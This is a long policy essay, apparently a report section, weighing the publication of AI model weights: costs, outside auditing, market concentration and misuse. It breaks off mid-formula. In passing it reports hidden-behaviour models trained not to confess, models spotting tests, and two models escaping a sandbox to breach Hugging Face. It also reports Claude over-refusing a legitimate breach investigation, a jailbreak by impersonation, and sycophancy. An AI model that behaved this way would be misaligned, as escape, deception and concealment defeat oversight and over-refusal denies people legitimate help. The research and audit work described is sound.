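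Another reason is safety, which is the one companies prefer to give. It is plausibly part of Anthropic's reason for withholding its weights, since the company has long warned about misuse of powerful models. But Anthropic also makes money by selling access to Claude, so, like OpenAI in 2020, it has both safety and commercial reasons to keep its weights private. A company's motives are easier to judge when those reasons conflict, and Moonshot is a partial example. It had strong commercial reasons to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it says it cut data about hacking from the model's training before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). So it made some concession to safety in how it built the model, but still published it.

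Withholding a model also achieves less when other companies release similar ones. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the House committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level.

### American companies that run Chinese models

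Some American companies use the free models, although American developers are the keenest to sell closed ones. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They examined the home-rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

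Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model it sells under its own name, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only because an independent developer recognised Moonshot's model.

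The chairmen found that American companies choose these Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the developers nothing. Because companies can use the models without buying anything, sales figures give little idea of how many do. The three companies that congressional investigators picked out can't show how many do either, but they do show that large businesses trust the models with routine work.

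The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment. American carriers bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

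DoorDash's answers suggest that the comparison with a telephone network is only partly right, because a network is much harder to replace than the models DoorDash uses. The company estimated that replacing one model, which it had embedded in a larger system, would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

### How far anyone can rely on it

A business can keep using a published model because the publisher cannot take the copy back, but the publisher may never release a successor. Successors matter because models fall behind within months and users need someone to correct the faults they discover. A business that built its products on Llama had no open successor of comparable ambition from Meta between April 2025, when Llama 4 came out, and October 2026. The model Meta released then was already weaker than what it was selling, and had a more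 demanding licence than many Chinese models.

The supply of open models has been steadier than any one company's commitment to publishing them. While Meta was holding back, Chinese companies released many. By Lambert's count, more than 20 of these were better than the best Western open-weight model until October, when Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, were released. So far, some challenger has always had something to gain by publishing. But most of the strongest open models now come from China, whose government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced systems. Such a restriction could remove several suppliers at once. The challengers' interests may also change. If Moonshot gets enough chips and customers to sell everything it can make, it will have the same reasons as OpenAI to withhold its next model.

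Voluntary publication may be good enough for a company that needs a cheap customer support assistant, because one capable open model can usually replace another. It is much less useful to people who want to examine a particular system. The weights of Kimi K3 don't help someone whom Claude or GPT-6 has treated unfairly, and that person can't obtain the weights of the model that made the decision unless its developer chooses to publish them.

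## What can outsiders check, with and without publication?

The main argument for making companies publish is that outsiders could then check the systems that affect them. How much they could check depends on what they want to know. Suppose letting agents use Wren to answer enquiries about flats, and a tenants' charity suspects that Wren is less helpful to people with foreign names. The charity can find out whether this is true without anybody publishing anything. Finding out why is much harder, and may not be possible even with the weights.

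Outsiders can have four levels of access to a model. At the first, they use the public service as any customer does. At the second, called structured access, the company lets chosen evaluators see more than customers can, usually under a contract. At the third, the company publishes the weights, and at the fourth it also publishes the training data and code.

| Question | Public service | Structured access | Weights | Weights, data and code |
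|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model respond to test prompts? | Yes, but only through the company's filters | Yes, often with the filters off | Yes, without the filters | Yes, without the filters |
| What happens inside it? | No | If the company allows it | Partly; the methods are weak | Partly, with the training history as a guide |
| Can others repeat the result? | Until the company changes the model | Only if the company admits them too | Yes | Yes, and they can repeat the training if they can afford it |
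| What did it learn from? | Hints at best | If the company shows them | Hints at best | Yes |
| Did anyone alter it after the test? | Hard to tell | Perhaps, from company records | Yes for a downloaded file; often for a hosted copy | The same as with weights |

### Testing from the outside

The charity could send Wren 10,000 enquiries that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the replies. The same enquiries would still work after Wren's maker redesigned the model. Researchers have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending out invented job applications. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI, argues that AI systems are well suited to such tests because they are easy to query repeatedly. It also argues that auditors need at least black-box access, in which the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out.

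It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. The charity's enquiries look like any others, so testing with them would probably give accurate results. A test of whether Wren would sabotage its owner's computers is much easier to recognise.

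If Wren's service declines to write an attack on a computer network, a customer also cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the request. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dealt with this problem in July 2026 when they compared Kimi K3 with closed American models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they ran the American models with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. In a test that required 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, the strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17.

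The institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for the other models. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 the same way it had tested earlier open-weight models once it could download the weights.

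Structured access can also reveal how a model arrives at an answer. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reported that when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before replying. An evaluator who reads this reasoning may find a plan to cheat that doesn't appear in the final answer.

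### What the weights add

An evaluator who has a model's weights can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, on a set of difficult science questions, to check its setup. It then ran nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance, two of which were not public.

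DeepSeek's own figures implied that its model matched American ones released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on science questions, with 90% against 96%, but on a private test of translating programs between programming languages it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI combined all the results on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

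CAISI could have put many of the same questions to DeepSeek's public service. It would then have had to trust that DeepSeek was serving the model it had announced, would not change the model during the testing, and would not give an American government examiner special treatment.

Public weights also let outsiders check CAISI's evaluation, which matters because CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it showed "American AI dominates". Anyone who doubts the newer result can download the model and rerun the public benchmarks, but not the private ones, which produced some of the widest gaps. CAISI has a good reason to keep those questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train on them, but outsiders then have to take part of the result on trust.

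Outsiders can also compare a commercial service with the published weights. Two people who download a model can confirm that their files are identical by computing a short digital fingerprint of each. A customer who uses the model through a hosting company has no file to check, and the host may have altered the model, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely to save money.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) present a way to detect whether a hosted model has been altered. They sent the same prompts to the hosted model and to a copy known to be genuine, collected several answers to each, and tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of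 Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

The test requires a genuine copy. Customers of a closed model can compare its current answers with those they saved last month, but they may not know which version, if either, an evaluator tested.

### Looking inside

Weights also let researchers examine what happens inside a model as it works. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that this white-box access allows much more scrutiny than questions and answers alone. The paper discusses techniques such as fine-tuning the model, using its internals to design attacks, and interpreting its internal activity.

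Interpretation has proved less useful than one might hope. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an investigator could find behaviours that the researchers had hidden in models. They started with Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had published, and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. For each behaviour they trained four versions of the model, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it, for a total of 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of them 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

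The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The researchers then added tools that either translate the model's internal activity into concepts people can read or change that activity to push the model towards a different answer. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to push models towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

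With the best tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued each one as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. This method raised the success rate to 58%, even though it did not involve examining the model's internals.

Despite that result, open weights still help outsiders. Many commercial services accept only messages in a chat format, so their customers couldn't use the best tool, but anyone who has the weights can give the model any text they like. The researchers also needed open weights to retrain Llama for the study, and they published the altered models for others to use.

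Still, these results make it hard to believe that experts can look through published weights and see what is wrong. The best method failed 42% of the time, even though the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. A more capable investigator would probably do better, and a behaviour that developed by accident might be easier or harder to find than a planted one. For now, though, sending thousands of paired enquiries is a much better use of the tenants' charity's time than studying Wren's internals.

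### What only the training data can show

If Wren does treat foreign names differently, the charity may want to know where it learned to do so, but it will find few clues in the weights. James Landay of Stanford HAI argues that without the training data, researchers cannot study how training shaped a model's cultural assumptions and can only guess from watching the finished system.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models together with their training data, training code and snapshots from earlier in training. In 2025, its researchers released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of words and word fragments of training text within seconds for passages that exactly match parts of an OLMo model's answer. A user who doubts a date in the answer can read the documents in which the same words appear and judge whether they are reliable. A match doesn't prove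 that the model learned the date from that document. Nobody could build such a tool for Kimi K3 or GPT-6 without their training data.

Open data can also change how outsiders interpret a test score. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, an early open model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, and counted how often the numbers in each problem appeared in the Pile. On some tasks, the model's accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. This suggested that GPT-J relied heavily on what it had seen often, though someone who saw only the average score might have concluded that it had learned to multiply moderately well. The researchers could not have made those counts from the weights.

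GPT-J is tiny by current standards, and the largest models may rely less on frequent examples. Outsiders can't repeat the study on those models because their developers keep the training data private. The charity would have the same difficulty with Wren. If it had the data, it could at least search for text about tenants and foreign names, and a university might retrain a small model with some of that text removed to see whether the difference disappeared.

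### Do many eyes find the flaws?

Supporters of open models often borrow a saying from open-source software, that many eyes make all bugs shallow. If enough people can read a program, someone will spot each flaw and someone will know how to fix it. Zuckerberg has used the comparison to argue that open models are safer than closed ones. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) accepts part of the argument. Many more people can attack an open model to find weaknesses, test it for prejudice and publish what they learn, while a company with a closed model decides who may examine it and can keep the findings to itself.

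The saying doesn't always hold, even for software. Heartbleed, a flaw in a program that protected much of the world's web traffic, sat in public code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. But after that, programmers could see which lines were at fault, and the correction was short. The maintainers published a new version, and website owners installed it.

Repairing a model is much less straightforward. Nobel and his co-authors give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit might come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders who have only the weights can do little more than guess. They can fine-tune the model to use the word less, but this doesn't fix the cause and may change other behaviour too. They can't easily send the correction back to the developer, as programmers do with software fixes, because nobody can predict with confidence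 how it would affect the rest of the model. The developer itself would probably have to find the cause and retrain the model.

Even a good fix doesn't reach the copies that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

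Old software has this problem too, since many people never install updates. The GPT-4o case fits the "many eyes" argument less well, because outsiders found a serious fault in a closed model and the company could remove it for everybody at once. But those users depended on OpenAI's willingness to act. If the company had denied the problem, they could have stopped using the model but not repaired it. A hospital running an open-weight model can fine-tune its own copy or keep using an older one, whatever the developer thinks.

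Publication probably reveals more faults, and it lets people with enough skill protect themselves. It is much less effective at getting repairs to everyone else.

### Inspectors inside the company

Companies that keep their weights private have begun to give some outsiders internal access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It has therefore started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

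METR soon found a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report that no one could have found from the weights. The public version said in August that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the company had plausibly passed a factor of two overall. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

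Anthropic uses the speed of its research as an early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. Outsiders would learn very little from a model's published weights about how quickly its developer was building the next one.

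However, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. This is better than publishing no conclusions, but other experts can't examine the same evidence and disagree, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

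OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to more of its staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

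Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its six-week review of how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, to models' raw chains of thought and to many records of past tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff's access is not comparable to an employee's.

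The terms do protect the lab's independence in some ways. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, controls the text of its report, and will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months, has also secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These terms are better than those for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

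### Audits, secure access and the EU

Unlike these pilots, an audit has a fixed standard to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, each of which would give the auditor stronger grounds for a conclusion than the last. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks testing several versions of one system and see a little private information. The second takes months and includes interviews with staff, unredacted safety documents and the ability to remove all the safeguards. At the third, auditors have white-box access for several years and can examine anything that concerns them.

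Transluce will see more in its pilot than the first level requires, but the pilot is too short for the second. It is far from meeting the third, since OpenAI can refuse to let Transluce look at something. The yearly audits that Illinois requires will mainly test compliance, but they should at least happen even when they are inconvenient for the company.

Technology may make it possible to admit more people. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying information without copying it, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A researcher writes a test, and the company approves it, runs it on its own machines and shares only the result. If the charity had such access to Wren, it could run an experiment on the model's internals without holding the weights, and a second researcher could later submit the same test to check the result. But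 the company would still approve each test, so it could refuse any it expected to go badly.

The European Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's agreement when the developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied with the AI Act, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access. Companies therefore can't choose their own examiners, but the Commission can use this power only for those two purposes. Poor treatment of tenants with foreign names would probably not count as a systemic risk, and the charity has no right to demand an evaluation. Even if the Commission did examine Wren, outsiders couldn't check its work, because the Commission must keep what it learns confidential.

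All of these substitutes rely on a small number of people. They can be very good at investigating the dangers assigned to them, but a company or an official chose those dangers in advance. The strongest case for publishing weights is that a student with an odd suspicion can follow it up without persuading anyone that it deserves attention. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that tests need to be repeatable and evaluators need expertise. Publication makes tests easier to repeat, but evaluators still need the expertise and computers to run them.

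### What publication leaves out

Even if a company published its model in full, the charity would not learn everything about the service that letting agents use. That service also includes filters, hidden instructions and perhaps a search tool, any of which could make the replies better or worse. An agent might have instructed Wren to favour applicants with a local rental history, which would put many recent immigrants at a disadvantage. The charity could download Wren, find that it treats every name alike and wrongly conclude that the service treats applicants fairly.

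The published model may also differ from the one in use. Meta gave Muse Spark extra safety training for its open release, so testing the download is not quite the same as testing the model Meta had been serving. Independent hosts can also introduce differences after publication. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines how different companies can offer a model under the same name but run it on different equipment and software, with visible effects on the service.

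The charity would need records of real conversations to find out how many people had received worse replies. A company that runs a closed service may have those records. A court or regulator might obtain them, or an evaluator inside the company might be allowed to study a sample. Casper and colleagues point out that even researchers find it hard to track where open-weight models spread and how people use them. If hundreds of letting agents ran Wren on their own computers, each would have its own records or none, and Wren's maker would have no records to provide.

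## Does publication spread power or mainly help large firms?

People who never intend to inspect a model may still want its weights published so that a few companies don't control the supply of the best AI. Companies with that control can set its price, decide what customers may do with it and cut off anyone they choose, and their home governments gain some of the same power over other countries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that the companies could also gain enough influence over regulators to keep new competitors out. Publication weakens their position because anyone with suitable computers can then run the model or sell access to it. But those computers are expensive, and a few large companies own most of them.

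### Cheaper models and more sellers

Once a model's weights are public, other companies can run it and charge less than its developer, as they could with Wren. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found this pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Sixteen companies offered the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

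Closed models were somewhat better on average, which explains part of the gap. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites two studies, one of them Nagle and Yue's, that found open models were 70–90% cheaper than closed models of equal ability.

Customers were slow to take advantage of this. Between May and September 2025, closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and took 96% of the revenue. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the last full week of November 2026, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the revenue. Customers were paying roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models, presumably for work they thought justified the price. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled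 56% of tokens in August on a second marketplace, run by the company Vercel.

Both marketplaces attract programmers who like to shop around. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1% of a market that excludes subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. The figures are good evidence that many developers will switch, but not that most of the world's AI use has moved to open models.

Customers who stay with a closed model may also pay less. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge, even without winning much of the market. This is plausible, but openness doesn't guarantee a low price. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the cost of running several models through the same tests. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Grok 4.5, a closed model,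 cost only $640.

Open weights also let a customer change host without changing model. According to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face has sent its customers' requests through OpenRouter since November 2026, and OpenRouter chooses among more than 80 hosts. Changing models takes more work, because a company may have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests, but some companies still do it. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

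### Running a model without its maker

A hospital that runs Wren on its own machines can keep its patients' records in the building. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle says some companies wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public. A local model also keeps working when the internet connection fails, and it avoids the delay of contacting a distant data centre. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which can't wait even a few tens of milliseconds for an answer.

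Anyone with a local copy of a model, including an attacker, can use it for a particular task without the developer's approval. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude, which refused much of the work because its safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. The investigators then made progress with a version of Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2.

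How much hardware this takes depends on the model. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how the free program llama.cpp made it practical to run language models on ordinary computers, partly by storing each weight in as few as four bits. At that precision, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Kimi K3 would take up about 1,400 gigabytes. In between, Patience reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studios, expensive desktop computers that a small firm can still afford. Serving thousands of people at once takes more hardware.

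### Small languages and national independence

Large companies have little reason to build good products for languages with few speakers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so a law requiring developers to publish all their training data would defeat one of the project's aims. Sweden trained its own model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages. With open weights, the next such project can fine-tune an existing model instead of training its own.

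A government ministry that rents a foreign model sends its questions to a foreign company's computers and may lose the service in a dispute. It can avoid both problems by running published weights on domestic computers. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and Taboga argues that such rules should distinguish a remote service from a copy that runs on trusted domestic machines. The local copy still needs testing because it may have faults or biases from its training.

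However, the supply of open models is concentrated. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese language models by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 942 million. In one week in November, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families made up 60.5% of open-weight use among scientific papers that relied on a single family of models.

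Download counts exaggerate Qwen's lead because automated programs repeatedly fetch small models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts at most one download per user per day and covers image, speech and other models as well as text models. By this count, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then collapsed as volunteers and small groups began adapting published models. Concentration rose again in 2025, but DeepSeek and Qwen together had only 14% of recent downloads. Publication let newcomers displace the leaders, though it hasn't stopped new leaders from emerging, and a country that adopts Qwen to escape American companies still depends on Alibaba for the next version.

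### Who owns the computers?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) make the best-known opposing case in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They argue that claims about open AI borrow ideas from free software and pay too little attention to how few companies dominate large-scale AI. Anyone can copy a free program and run it on a cheap computer, but a large model needs scarce chips, electricity and specialist staff for as long as people use it.

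*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how this advantage grows. Companies with more computing power train better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more computing power. Publishing one model's weights doesn't give anyone else the means to compete on the next model.

Publication may even send business to the largest firms. If Wren's maker publishes the weights, Amazon can sell access to Wren to its existing customers from data centres it already owns. Whoever hosts Wren buys chips, most likely from Nvidia. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% from one Friday to the following Monday. But its quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in a year, as Taboga reports, because people used far more AI as it got cheaper.

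Investors reacted differently to Kimi K3 in July 2026. Over two days, shares in Zhipu fell 35% and those in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have cloud services and many other products, lost about 1% each. Taboga concludes that open weights move profits from companies that mainly sell models to those that own related assets, such as data centres and customer relationships. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a general fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected trading on those days.

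A company that hosts a model can also see which answers users correct or abandon, and use those records to train a better model. If a hundred companies host Wren, each sees a fraction of the conversations and Wren's maker may see none, while OpenAI collects ChatGPT's in one place. The drawback of the hospital's privacy is that nobody outside it can learn from the mistakes its copy makes.

Even software for running models at home has drawn in large companies. Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 accepted changes to one such program, llama.cpp. Independent contributors made about 65% of the changes in the project's first months but about 30% by 2026, as the core team and corporate employees took over more of the work. Code for Nvidia's chips received more attention than code for any other hardware. In February 2026, the project's founders joined Hugging Face. The program is still open source,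 so others could continue it separately if Hugging Face neglected it, but they would have to find the staff.

These are good reasons to doubt that publication alone will spread power widely. They are weaker reasons for keeping models closed, because the same companies would still own the chips and data centres and would face fewer competitors. Hosting has also become more competitive, with the number of hosts on OpenRouter rising from 78 to 131 in a year.

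The objection is stronger against a legal duty to publish than against voluntary publication. A company that publishes by choice has usually worked out how it will benefit. A duty would also apply to a start-up whose model is its only valuable asset. Amazon or Google could then sell that model more cheaply than the start-up could, so a rule meant to weaken the largest companies might remove some of their challengers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that lost revenue of this kind could discourage investment in new models.

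### The case for public AI

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) accept much of this objection in *If open source is to win, it must go public* and conclude that governments should supply what published weights lack. They argue that weights are "inert" until somebody pays to run them, adapts them to local needs and builds a usable product. They want public money for all of this work and for the original training, access for people outside the big technology companies, and control by institutions that answer to the public. They would also require private companies to make commitments about openness and safety.

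Parts of such a system already exist. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers study and alter the internals of open-weight models without owning the hardware. The European Union has extended its shared supercomputing programme to include "AI Factories", which offer European users computing power to train AI, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

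Tan and colleagues take seriously the objection that public bodies are slow and easily captured by private interests. They answer that governments also produced GPS and the internet, and that institutions such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, are well run. But a particle accelerator stays useful for decades, while a leading model falls behind within months, so a public developer would continually need new money and chips. Attracting users is also hard. Tan and colleagues report that in May 2025, people downloaded a small Llama model 6 million times a month and a comparable OLMo model 29,000 times.

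Public hosting of models that others have already trained looks more achievable. It would let a university or a small charity use a large model without a contract with Amazon. It would not weaken Nvidia's position, since the public data centre would need chips too. The authors also concede that Meta and other companies that publish models would benefit if taxpayers paid to run them. A public host would have to decide whether to keep users' conversations. These can help improve a model, but many people would not want a government body to have them.

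### Which benefits can wait?

Some proposals would delay the publication of the most capable models. Most of these benefits don't require such a model, so a delay would not prevent them. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million. These figures understate the importance of large models, because a cloud company can download one once and serve it to millions. Still, Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that fits on a phone, and a speech model for te reo Māori depends more on good recordings than on trillions of parameters. A delay that covered only frontier models would not affect this work or take away the model the hospital already runs.

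Stronger models matter more for difficult work. An earlier study of OpenRouter's data, *State of AI* (2026), found that customers tended to use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found much the same division in test results. Open models gave the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models made the fewest errors. Competition at the top of the market therefore requires open models close to the frontier. A government also needs such models if it wants to do advanced research or defend its networks without foreign help. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, it relied on one of the strongest open models then available.

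Suppose a company processes 10 billion tokens a month with a closed model at $2 per million, for a monthly bill of $20,000. An equally capable open model that is 70–90% cheaper would save it $14,000 to $18,000 a month, so a six-month delay in publishing that model would cost the company $84,000 to $108,000. The delay would cost it nothing if an older open model could do the job. The loss could also continue after the open model is published, because a company that has built its products around a closed model may decide that switching isn't worth the trouble.

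Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months, but customers still moved to them in large numbers. A compulsory six-month wait would increase the lag to about ten months, which might be too long for customers with the hardest work.

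## How are published models misused, and how much does publication add?

Criminals can use Wren's published files to run it without its maker, just as a hospital can. Some criminals already use published models, most clearly to make sexual abuse imagery. But criminals also misuse closed models, and many did a lot of damage before they had AI. Publication is responsible only for the harm that would not have happened without it. That harm is probably large for sexual abuse imagery, likely to grow for cyberattacks, and very uncertain for biological weapons.

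### What a developer gives up

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' networks. The group, which Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state, went after about 30 targets and got into a few. Anthropic traced the activity over about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the case as the moment when AI went from assisting hackers to doing most of the hacking.

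Anthropic could intervene because every request passed through its own service. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer could not have read their requests or cut off their access. It also could not have updated their copy or stopped them from removing the safeguards trained into the model.

Some supervision can continue after a model is published. A company that hosts Wren for paying customers can filter requests and ban people, just as Wren's maker would. But this does little to stop a criminal who has the hardware to run Wren or finds a less careful host.

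The controls on closed models also fail. The hackers got Claude to help by posing as employees of a security company, and Anthropic stopped them only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

Developers of closed models supply much of the public evidence about misuse because they can see how people use their models. Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite AI companies' own security analyses when they report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Nobody can monitor the use of downloaded models in the same way, so a shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that misuse of open models is rare.

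### How to calculate marginal risk

Researchers call the harm that publication adds its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In its simplest form, it is:

marginal risk = (p1 − p0) × H

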